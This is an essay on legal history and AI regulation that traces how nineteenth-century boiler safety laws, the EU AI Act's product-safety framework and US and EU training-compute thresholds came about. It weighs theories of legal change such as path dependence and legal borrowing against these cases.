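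The British history of steam boilers on land is a more serious problem for the model. Peter Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) opens with a boiler explosion at a bobbin factory beside a school. The factory collapsed and buried 25 children playing outside, killing eight. Between 1863 and 1868 boiler explosions killed 390 people, according to figures Bartrip cites, while 244 railway passengers died. By the 1850s boilers were already killing more people than accidents in all the textile factories covered by the Factory Acts. MacDonagh had used the Factory Act of 1844 as a prime example of Parliament having to act because a situation was intolerable, so on his model a law on boilers should soon have followed.

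Parliament took decades to legislate on boiler explosions. An 1864 bill would have compensated the families of people killed through a boiler owner's neglect. Another bill followed in the session of 1868–69, and in 1870 the House of Commons set up a select committee, which ran out of time and published its evidence without a report. The House reappointed it, and in 1871 Conservative and Liberal members together promoted a further bill. In 1877 an assistant factory inspector complained that many factory boilers were still not inspected at all. Parliament passed an Act in 1882, but even then it provided only for investigations after an explosion, including explosions that killed nobody, which coroners had no power to examine.

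One likely reason for the delay is that private companies already offered boiler owners insurance with inspection. Members of Parliament could tell themselves that the market was dealing with the problem, although owners who didn't buy the insurance escaped inspection. Britain had access to much the same engineering knowledge as the United States, where Congress had required pressure tests for steamboat boilers in 1852. The comparison isn't exact, because the American law protected passengers on boats and the British campaign was mostly about factories. But it suggests that neither a high death toll nor a known remedy is enough to produce a law.

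### Difficulties in applying this to AI law

Most of these theories come from the study of courts and private law. Gordon complained that lawyers treated appeal court decisions as if they represented the whole legal system, and his own survey left out administrative law because his predecessors had rarely counted it as legal history. AI safety law consists almost entirely of statutes, codes and standards, with hardly any judgments. Its insiders are the staff who draft bills and the lawyers who advise committees. They are trained in their own tradition, which has standard ways of writing definitions, penalties and effective dates. But they work for politicians who can overrule them, so theories based on independent judges probably overstate how much insiders control.

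A young field also has little doctrine of its own, so its drafters borrow from older fields such as product safety, consumer protection and negligence. An internal explanation is therefore incomplete unless it covers why they chose one of those fields over the others. The EU's choice of product law, for instance, might reflect the Commission's long experience with it, or which department led the drafting. Legal form can hide an outside cause in this way, and Gordon thought highly formal legal arguments were especially likely to do so.

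Technical knowledge doesn't fit neatly into either internal or external explanations of legal change. The Franklin Institute's boiler experiments are internal history to a historian of science, but an outside influence to a historian of law. Technical knowledge can also become part of the law. Suppose that researchers advise a legislature to regulate models above a certain amount of training compute, and the legislature writes that number into a statute. A drafter in another state may then copy the number because it is already law, without asking whether the evidence still supports it. The number is the same in both statutes, but the second drafter has used it as a precedent. It therefore makes sense to treat technical knowledge as a separate driver, and to ask whether the drafters of each text relied on evidence or on an earlier text.

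Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that develop them. This is a further problem for AI safety law, and one that the Franklin Institute's work did not raise, because the Institute didn't own steamboats. A company that tells a committee that a test is impracticable may be right, and may also be bargaining over the law.

The record is also short. The first AI safety statutes date from 2024, and Hurst thought that only a view over several generations could reveal the long-run effects of lawmaking and the habits behind it. It is therefore too early for a fair test of theories about slow processes, such as drift.

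The term "AI legislation" may mislead because it covers laws on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk, and a theory that explains one may not explain the other. Gordon criticised historians for using a similarly broad label when they described a single nineteenth-century "codification movement" that lumped together merchants who wanted to collect debts more efficiently and farmers who wanted to avoid paying them.

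### Four predictions

The theories are still specific enough to yield predictions about AI safety law, four of which are worth testing against what has happened since 2021.

Path dependence implies that the first AI safety statutes should borrow their form from an older field of law, because a new field has no procedures of its own and inventing them takes a lot of work. Almost any statute resembles some earlier one, so a general resemblance is weak evidence for this. A borrowed feature that suits AI badly is much better evidence, since somebody designing the law from scratch would have had no reason to include it. Britain's Locomotive Act, which applied rules meant for heavy steam engines to light motor cars, is an example of such a misfit. A first statute whose coverage, triggers and enforcement had no close legal precedent would count against the prediction. So would a series of drafts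 in which the novel design came first and lawyers added familiar terms only at the end.

Watson's theory implies that legislatures will copy texts from other jurisdictions. But two states that require incident reports may simply have faced the same problem, as Dyson's warnings imply. Scholars of manuscripts show that one scribe copied another by finding the same mistake in both texts. The equivalent in a statute is a shared arbitrary detail, such as an odd phrase, an unexplained number or a list in the same unusual order. Dyson also describes the comparative lawyer Rodolfo Sacco's idea that a core legal rule can take on different shells in different places. We should therefore expect legislatures to copy definitions with fewer changes than enforcement provisions, which have to fit local agencies and courts.

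If legislatures knew of each other's laws but still wrote their own definitions and duties, that would count against Watson's theory. Similar texts would be weak support for it if they came from the same expert report, because the legislatures would have followed the same advice rather than borrowed each other's law. Evidence of copying also doesn't show why legislators wanted to copy. Companies may have lobbied for identical rules to save money, in which case borrowing explains only the wording of the laws, and the decision to copy was a result of bargaining.

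If MacDonagh was right, regulators' experience should begin to drive amendments. A public body must first receive information and learn from it, as California's Office of Emergency Services may do from developers' incident reports. The best confirmation would be an official report that describes a gap in the law, followed by an amendment that closes it. Amendments passed before the original duties applied to anyone would count against the model, because regulators would have had no experience to learn from. So would years of official reports with no legislative response, as happened with British boilers. If officials in two places had similar experience but asked for different powers, Parris's emphasis on ideas would look stronger than MacDonagh's emphasis on circumstances.

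The steamboat disasters suggest a last prediction, that shocks affect when laws pass more than what they contain. Legislators who have to act quickly tend to use a bill that already exists. We can test this by comparing the text from before the shock with the text that passed. We should doubt the effect on timing if no law follows a major incident, and doubt that content changes less if the law has new clauses aimed at the incident's particular features.

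Britain's Coal Mines Act of 1842 shows that the prediction can fail in this second way. An official report had shocked the public with descriptions and pictures of women and children at work underground, some of them barely dressed. Parliament responded by banning all women and girls, and boys under ten, from underground work, but did little about the dangers to adult miners. Heesom records that Lord Radnor said in the debate that the main argument for the bill was the "indecency" of the system, not its hardship. The scandal affected the Act's content as well as its timing, because it determined which problem Parliament thought it was solving.

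## The EU's 2021 proposal: AI as a product under existing safety law

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to regulate many AI systems much as EU law already regulated toys, lifts and medical devices. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would check the software against a list of legal requirements and attach a CE mark, which also appears on phone chargers. Three years earlier the Commission had wanted no AI law, and the expert group it then set up wrote mainly about ethics and fundamental rights.

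### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, gives several reasons why the Commission was reluctant to regulate AI in 2018. Europe seemed to be falling behind the United States and China, and industry warned that regulation would make this worse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also took effect that year, and a new AI law would have implied that it was already out of date. But the public had become suspicious of technology companies, especially after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica allegedly used targeted advertising to manipulate voters. The Commission therefore promised in its 2018 strategy that AI would respect European values, and it asked a group of experts for voluntary guidelines.

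The High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members, about half of them from industry and the rest from universities and civil society. Its guidelines of April 2019 set out seven requirements for "trustworthy AI": human oversight, technical robustness, data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. In June 2019 the group called for new law in a second, less noticed report. It recommended rules proportionate to risk, a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks, checks before use, and redress for people harmed by AI systems. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised legislation. Smuha thinks we will never know whether the report influenced her.

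The Commission's plan, a White Paper published in February 2020, divided AI systems into high-risk ones and all others, and suggested that developers of high-risk systems carry out a "conformity assessment" like the ones in product law. It did not take up the precautionary approach. The April 2021 proposal kept the product model but had four levels of risk, including a short list of banned uses. *Responsible AI Liability Schemes* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022) notes that the Commission proposed a new regulation on machinery the same day, so it was revising ordinary product law alongside its AI rules.

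### How the product safety system works

The EU calls its system for product safety the New Legislative Framework. The current version dates from 2008, but the basic design is from 1985. Before then, European legislators tried to write technical specifications into the laws themselves, as the US Congress did for boilers in 1852, and they could spend years negotiating over a single type of product. The 1985 reform left legislators to state the result they wanted and engineers to work out how to achieve it. The system has five steps:

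1. The statute sets essential requirements in general terms. For high-risk AI systems these cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write harmonised standards that supply the detail. For the AI Act it asked two, CEN and CENELEC. A company may ignore the standards, but it must then find its own way to prove that it complies.
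3. Someone carries out a conformity assessment before the product goes on sale. For many products the manufacturer does this itself. For riskier ones it must use an approved outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body.
4. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which lets it sell the product in every member state.
5. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a product.

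The framework relies heavily on manufacturers because they know the design best. Under EU medicines law, by contrast, a public authority carries out the assessment, as *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) points out.

The AI Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as lifts and medical devices. The assessor adds the AI requirements to the existing check. The second is AI for listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and migration, where the main concern is people's rights. In seven of these areas, the provider (the Act's term for the company that develops or sells a system) assesses its own system. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider needs an outside assessor unless it has followed harmonised standards. Kaminski and Selbst observe that independent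 assessors therefore tend to check for safety risks, while providers tend to assess risks to rights themselves.

### What Article 114 allowed

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they don't mention AI. The Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. Marusvić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains the limits that the EU's Court of Justice has set on this power. In 2000, the court annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising. It held that the EU may use Article 114 against future obstacles to trade if they are likely and the law is designed to prevent them, but not if harmonising the market is only incidental to another purpose, such as public health.

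The AI Act's preamble addresses this test by stating that some member states had already explored national AI rules and that differing rules could fragment the market. Product law also fits the test well, because a CE mark is meant to let goods circulate after one set of checks. A statute that mainly gave people rights against public agencies would have been harder to justify as a market measure. Even though the Act is written as product law, Smuha thinks it is uncertain whether the treaty basis covers AI in the public sector. The legislators added Article 16, the treaty's article on data protection, as a legal basis for some rules on police use of biometrics.

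But Article 114 can't fully explain why the Commission chose to treat AI as a product. Four months earlier, it had proposed the Digital Services Act under the same article, and that law requires large online platforms to assess their risks but does not use CE marks. Liability law offered another model. In October 2020 the European Parliament had passed a resolution containing a complete draft regulation on AI liability, which would have compensated victims after harm occurred. The Commission left liability until last and withdrew its eventual proposal in 2025. Departmental habit also seems an unlikely explanation, since the Commission's digital policy department led the work on the AI Act and a different department handles product law.

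Kaminski and Selbst suggest that the EU wanted to attract AI business. The Act's first article gives the "uptake" of trustworthy AI the same standing as the protection of health, safety and rights, and regulating a technology's risks generally means assuming that people will use it and that its faults need fixing. Product law suited this aim because companies could check most systems themselves. The Commission also didn't have to propose a new European agency to approve them. So the treaty made product law convenient, but politics probably explains why the Commission chose it over the alternatives.

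### Risk management, from medical devices to AI

Article 9 of the proposed AI Act, on risk management, follows the 2017 Medical Device Regulation almost clause by clause. That regulation expanded a rule from a 1993 directive into a full risk management system. The rule required makers of medical devices to deal with risks in a fixed order: design them out where possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, then tell users about any remaining risk.

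| | Medical Device Regulation, 2017 | Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Continuous and iterative, over the device's whole lifecycle | The same, for an AI system | The same |
| What to identify | Known and foreseeable hazards of each device | Known and foreseeable risks of each system | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
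| Uses to consider | Intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | The same | The same |
| Order of measures | Safe design, protective measures, information and training | The same, with "mitigation and control" as the second step | The same as the proposal |
| When to stop | When the remaining risk from each hazard, and overall, is acceptable | The same | The same |

The details point to copying rather than to similar problems producing similar rules. Both laws require companies to establish, implement, document and maintain the system, with the same four verbs in the same order. The drafters of the AI proposal also changed "hazards" to "risks" in the clause on what to identify, but left "each hazard" in the clause on when to stop. Someone writing the article from scratch would have had no reason to switch terms halfway through.

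The table also shows that "fundamental rights" entered this clause only after 2021. Legislators widened what the clause protects but kept a method that engineers had developed for physical injury. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the resulting language "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to the safety-regulation principle that companies should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

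The method works well for a product like a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein. The pump might deliver too much, so the manufacturer limits the flow, adds an alarm and warns nurses about the remaining danger. It then weighs the small chance of injury that is left against the benefit to patients. If a program for ranking job applicants tends to mark women down, the provider can adjust the training data, have a person review rejections and describe the program's limits in the instructions, but it must then decide whether any bias that remains is acceptable. The patient who bears the pump's risk also benefits from the pump, while a woman who loses a job to a biased program gets nothing in return. It is hard to say, even in principle, how much risk management is enough, and *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) is devoted to the question.

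### Product safety and fundamental rights

Almada and Petit (2022), in *The EU AI Act*, call the draft law a "legal medley" of product safety and fundamental rights. They argue that the combination can fail if it does not account for structural differences between the two bodies of law. In an earlier summary, they warn that the Act may deliver too little product safety and too little protection of fundamental rights.

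Product law and rights law define failure differently. Product law accepts some harm, and recalls exist because dangerous goods will sometimes reach buyers. A court applying rights law normally asks whether someone violated a person's rights, even if nobody else was affected. Harm to rights is also harder to measure. A laboratory can test how much lead a toy contains, but there is no agreed unit for lost dignity. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act*, the danger from AI also usually lies in unpredictable outputs rather than in the product itself. The two traditions also give the decision to different people. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) reports that CE marks and harmonised standards had never before served to certify compliance with fundamental rights. Ho-Dac (2023) found that the proposal linked standards to fundamental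 rights without explaining how the two should relate.

Almada and Petit organise their argument around three familiar problems in the study of law and technology. The first is pacing, because technology changes faster than legislation. The second is a mismatch between means and ends, which the published article, *The EU AI Act* (2025), reframes as a problem of the "regulatory lens", the way a legal category affects what regulators notice. The third is the path dependence of institutions.

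This argument is persuasive, but the contrast between the two traditions is easy to overstate. Courts weigh interests in rights cases too, and governments may limit most rights for a good enough reason. The traditions differ more in who weighs the interests and when. A court decides after hearing from the person affected and has to give its reasons in public, whereas under Article 9 the provider decides for itself before it knows whom the system will affect.

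Kaminski and Selbst take the criticism further. They write that the Act treats AI systems like elevators or children's toys, when many are part of a bureaucratic decision-making process. For example, if a welfare office buys a program to flag possible fraud, whether it treats claimants fairly depends partly on the program and partly on things the office controls, including how high a score triggers an investigation, whether staff have time to question the results, and whether claimants can appeal. The Act puts most of the duties on the vendor, while the office must mainly follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its records. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which Kaminski wrote with Rebecca Crootof and Nicholson Price, had criticised the draft Act on similar grounds, concluding that "nobody is really responsible for the human-machine system as a whole".

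In their view, the product approach also weakens individual redress. Under the GDPR, someone can complain to a data protection authority and sue if the authority does nothing, and national courts can refer questions to the Court of Justice. The AI Act creates no comparable right to sue, so the Court of Justice may get fewer chances to decide what the Act means for fundamental rights. Many of the officials who enforce the Act will have trained in product safety. Finland, for instance, planned to make its transport and communications agency the main point of contact.

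In June 2021, European data protection authorities complained that the affected individual was a "blind spot" in the proposal. The final Act added a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and it requires public bodies and some private ones to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. The authorities had also wanted outside assessors for high-risk systems, but did not get them.

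The product model also depends on a system having an intended purpose. That works for a fraud detector, but not for a general model that can write poetry and summarise medical records. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators had to add separate rules for such models. Path dependence would lead us to expect this kind of misfit.

### The case for a familiar form

Defenders of the product approach can reply that it let the EU start with existing institutions and procedures. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) expects the Act to benefit from the tools and skills that regulators and companies developed under earlier product laws, although it also sees serious difficulties. *Free Movement of Goods* (2024), a paper on goods in general by the employers' federation BusinessEurope, argues that the single market cannot exist without a functioning New Legislative Framework. The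 GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also still apply alongside the Act, and Kaminski and Selbst accept that this partly justifies leaving individual rights to other laws.

The reply is convincing for AI inside lifts or medical devices, whose makers have used CE marks for decades. It is much weaker for recruitment software or a welfare office's fraud detector, since neither the companies nor the product inspectors have dealt with such a system before. Some governments also chose bodies other than their existing product regulators. Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency, Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities, and others set up new bodies.

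The familiar form of the law also gives companies less certainty than they might expect. They know the procedure, but the Act's requirements are broad, and the standards meant to explain them were so late that the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. Cabral doubts that even the Act's fixed lists of high-risk systems give businesses the certainty they are meant to provide. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, also wants AI rules to build on established law, but he would use liability and anti-discrimination law, so preferring familiar law doesn't have to mean choosing product safety law.

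Using the product safety framework to protect fundamental rights may even damage the framework. ANEC and BEUC, two European consumer groups, accept in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that harmonised standards help to keep dangerous products off the market, but they object when standards bodies in effect make law on fundamental rights. If people stop trusting standards bodies on AI, they may also trust them less on products such as toys.

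### What the experts changed

The expert group most clearly influenced the law's requirements for high-risk systems. Its calls for human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency all became legal duties. Some of these duties reflect technical knowledge. For example, the Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative, and researchers had shown that systems often make more mistakes about groups that are scarce in their data. Other parts of the group's advice, such as environmental wellbeing and redress, had little effect on the 2021 text.

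The group had less influence over who would check AI systems. In 2019 it had asked for oversight before use, which could mean either a conformity assessment or approval by a public agency. The Commission chose the product model in the White Paper, before the public had commented on that paper, and kept the model despite heavy criticism.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, studied the consultations and found that the Commission disregarded the evidence on several important points, including whether to write a single law for all uses of AI or separate rules for each sector. They conclude that the drafters cared more about consistency with EU values and existing EU legislation than about the evidence. But a public consultation mostly collects opinions, so disregarding the responses is not the same as disregarding science. For many of the harms in question,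 such as violations of human rights, there was also little to measure.

The experts recommended special treatment for unacceptable risks in 2019. The Commission left this out in 2020 but included a list of banned uses in its 2021 proposal. Kaminski and Selbst trace almost all of the Act's bans to news stories about particular systems, so publicity may have led the Commission to include them after expert advice had failed to.

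The Commission's proposal defined AI broadly and listed the techniques that counted in an annex, which the Commission could update as the field changed. Legislators replaced this technical part of the proposal with a definition modelled on the OECD's, to match what other countries were using.

The Council and the Parliament left the proposal's product structure in place. In December 2022 the Council added an exemption that let companies decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list was not high-risk. In June 2023 the Parliament asked for stronger rights and remedies, but it accepted both the exemption and the conformity assessments.

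## Training compute as a legal trigger, 2023–2025

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so anyone who wanted special rules for the most powerful ones had to define them by a property of the model itself. In 2023 the United States and the EU both chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order on AI set the threshold at 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act, whose text negotiators settled that winter, set it at 10^25.

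### How to estimate training compute

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it processes text in small pieces called tokens, most of them a short word or part of a longer one, and software adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Engineers estimate the total work with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

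Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used an amount of training compute above the EU's threshold but below the American one.

The thresholds count the total floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, not the speed at which they are performed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a 2024 report on these laws, mistakenly gives the thresholds in operations per second, a common error.

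Developers can also calculate the same total from the hardware. If 16,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity, they perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations in about 65 days. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's threshold. Someone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was well over the threshold.

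### The American line

Months before the executive order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper whose co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold. It argued that a compute threshold is simple and objective, and that developers can tell before training whether a model will cross it. Training at that scale would have cost about $100 million in computing alone at the time, so any company that crossed the threshold could also afford to comply with the rules. But the paper made no definite recommendation and found none of the available definitions fully satisfying.

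The executive order of October 2023 used the same number without giving a source. Its drafters may have taken it from the paper, but the only explicit account of their reasoning is second-hand. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's account of a White House briefing, where an official explained that the threshold was set so that it would probably catch the next generation of the best models but none of the current ones. The research organisation Epoch estimated that GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about a fifth of 10^26.

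Epoch had also found that the compute used to train AI models was doubling every six months. At that rate, a model trained with five times as much compute as GPT-4 would appear about 14 months after it. It took longer than that. No public model had crossed the threshold by September 2024, according to ABC News, and Kaminski and Selbst report that Epoch had found only one by May 2025, among more than 300 it had studied.

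The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* summarises as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to turn this definition into a technical test, and used the 10^26 compute threshold as a stand-in until then. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it set a much lower threshold of 10^23.

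Existing law shaped the order's requirements more than its compute threshold. Biden had no new statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industry and national security. Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order did not specify what would happen if a model failed a test. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that using the Act even to compel disclosure was "very aggressive", and that action against an unsafe developer would be on weaker legal ground.

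President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By then California's legislators had already taken the order's stopgap threshold of 10^26 as a precedent for SB 1047, where they combined it with a test based on training cost, and they later used it again in SB 53.

### Europe negotiates over general-purpose models

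The Council of the EU made the first attempt to fit general-purpose models into the AI Act in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Smuha calls its provisions modest. They would have applied some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to decide later which rules would apply and how.

The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. It wanted every company that supplied a foundation model, whatever the model's size, to assess and reduce the risks, document the model and register it in an EU database. Its text contained no compute threshold, so the 10^25 threshold must have entered the negotiations later.

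By October 2023 negotiators were discussing a tiered approach, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against it. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications and leave models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code.

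France and Germany each had a promising model developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had argued publicly against strict rules for models. That makes industrial policy a likely motive. But the argument for regulating applications was also respectable, and it fitted the original proposal, which had regulated uses.

The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, after three days of talks. It created two tiers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heavier duties of Article 55, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

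Parliament got binding duties, enforced by the Commission instead of 27 national authorities. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and those in the lower tier don't have to assess systemic risks. The idea of tiers predates the November paper, but the paper probably helped keep the lower tier's duties light.

### Experts, lawyers and negotiators

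Researchers gave legislators compute as a proxy for capability. They had shown that models trained with more compute tend to perform better on a wide range of tasks, and they could measure compute before a model existed. Without that knowledge, legislators would probably have relied on a vaguer test of capability or on the number of users. The Act also lists the number of users among its criteria, and it presumes that a model offered to 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the market.

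Lawyers turned the proxy into a rebuttable presumption, which the law treats as true until someone shows otherwise. The 1838 Steamboat Act had used the same device when it presumed negligence after a boiler burst. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new statute. These powers let legislators adopt a rough number without having to defend it as correct.

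The two tiers are the clearest product of political bargaining. No technical finding implied that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations needs a systemic risk assessment but one trained with 9 × 10^24 does not.

The choice of number is harder to attribute. The European Commission explains that its threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. On Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the EU threshold and well below the American one. Both governments had access to the same science, but they chose different thresholds because the EU wanted to regulate the leading models of the day, while the White House wanted to exempt those models and receive reports on their successors.

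If negotiators chose 10^25 to protect European companies, they chose badly, because the American threshold of 10^26 would have served European developers much better. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated that training a model above the EU's threshold cost roughly $10 million, and guessed that one of Mistral's models was already above it. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. The Commission later put the cost at tens of millions of euros. By May 2025, about 20 models had crossed 10^25.

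| Threshold | Source | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
| 10^23, biological data | The same order | The same reports |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, 2024 | A presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest |
| 10^23 | Commission guidelines, 2025 | An indication that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text |

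### What a fixed number misses

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers might train models with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, or effectively about a million times as much after accounting for better algorithms. The algorithms would thus contribute a factor of 1,000, so a developer could match a model that once needed 10^25 operations with about 10^22. DeepSeek is an early example. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the view that the company reached frontier capabilities with less compute, while large numbers of other models were probably crossing the EU's line.

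A threshold can therefore both catch ordinary models as computing gets cheaper and miss dangerous ones as algorithms improve. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* traces the spread of these thresholds. In separate comments on a draft report for California, LawAI warned that a law will drift away from its target if nobody updates it.

A second objection is that training compute leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so our 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 100 times as much computation and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same.

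Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on text generated by a large one, causes a similar problem because the small model picks up some of the large one's abilities. The AI Act's preamble partly addresses this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data. But if the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens, using 8 × 10^23 operations, and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them with another 5 × 10^22, the total is still less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. The small model won't match the large one in everything, but it may match it in the one area that worries a regulator.

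Companies might also design their models to avoid the rule. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Henshall that a threshold could encourage developers to seek the same performance with slightly less compute. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how seed companies responded to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules targeted one laboratory technique, so the companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky.

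The most basic objection is that compute doesn't measure danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, wrote in 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Research on scaling does link compute to performance, but the link between performance and harm is much less certain. A widely used model of modest size may cause more harm than a larger one that few people can use.

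### Why legislators keep using it

Supporters concede most of this. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told ABC News that the thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want, but that compute is "sort of the best thing we have". He thought some critics simply wanted no regulation.

A better reply is that the threshold only has to determine which models get a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for this limited role and finds that the EU's rules mostly follow it. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. A university or small company can be fairly sure, without paying for an evaluation, that the heaviest duties don't apply to it.

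Wang and colleagues would allow technical proxies only as a last resort, after rules about uses have proved impractical. They also require that the harm be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and that the benefits of a technical rule outweigh its drawbacks. There is a reasonable case that catastrophic risks meet these conditions, because a government can't wait for a disaster and then sue. Hiring discrimination does not meet them, because regulators can examine the hiring system directly. The objection that compute is a poor indicator of most harms is therefore much stronger against a general AI law than against one limited to catastrophes.

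Governments can instead test capabilities directly. A 2026 US executive order does this with a classified benchmarking process that determines which systems count as covered frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Such tests are closer to what governments care about, but nobody can run them before a model exists, and developers can't easily predict the result of a secret test. They are therefore better for deciding what to do next than for early warning, where compute works better.

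Regulators could also let the threshold change automatically. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested lowering it by a formula as algorithms improve, much as some US laws adjust sums of money for inflation. The AI Act has no such formula, so the Commission must decide on each change, and people disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26, although better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

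That paper also notes that neither the EU nor the US rules created an independent technical way to check the compute companies report. The Commission can ask for records, and outsiders can make rough estimates from published model sizes or the number of chips in a data centre. But companies now often keep these details secret, so compute is a much less objective measure for everyone else than for a developer with access to its own logs.

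### Counting compute for modified models

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the US order did not specify whether this extra computation counted towards its threshold. The AI Act's preamble counts fine-tuning done before release. But the Act itself gave no compute figure for when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result.

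The Commission filled the gap with guidelines in July 2025. A company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model in the earlier example, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

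This rule spares almost every business that adapts a model to its own needs. It is a poor guide to danger, however, because a company could remove the safeguards from a model with systemic risk using very little computation, far below the one-third threshold. In its 2023 order, the White House had already asked for a public consultation on the risks of people fine-tuning openly available models or removing their safeguards (Federal Register, 2023).

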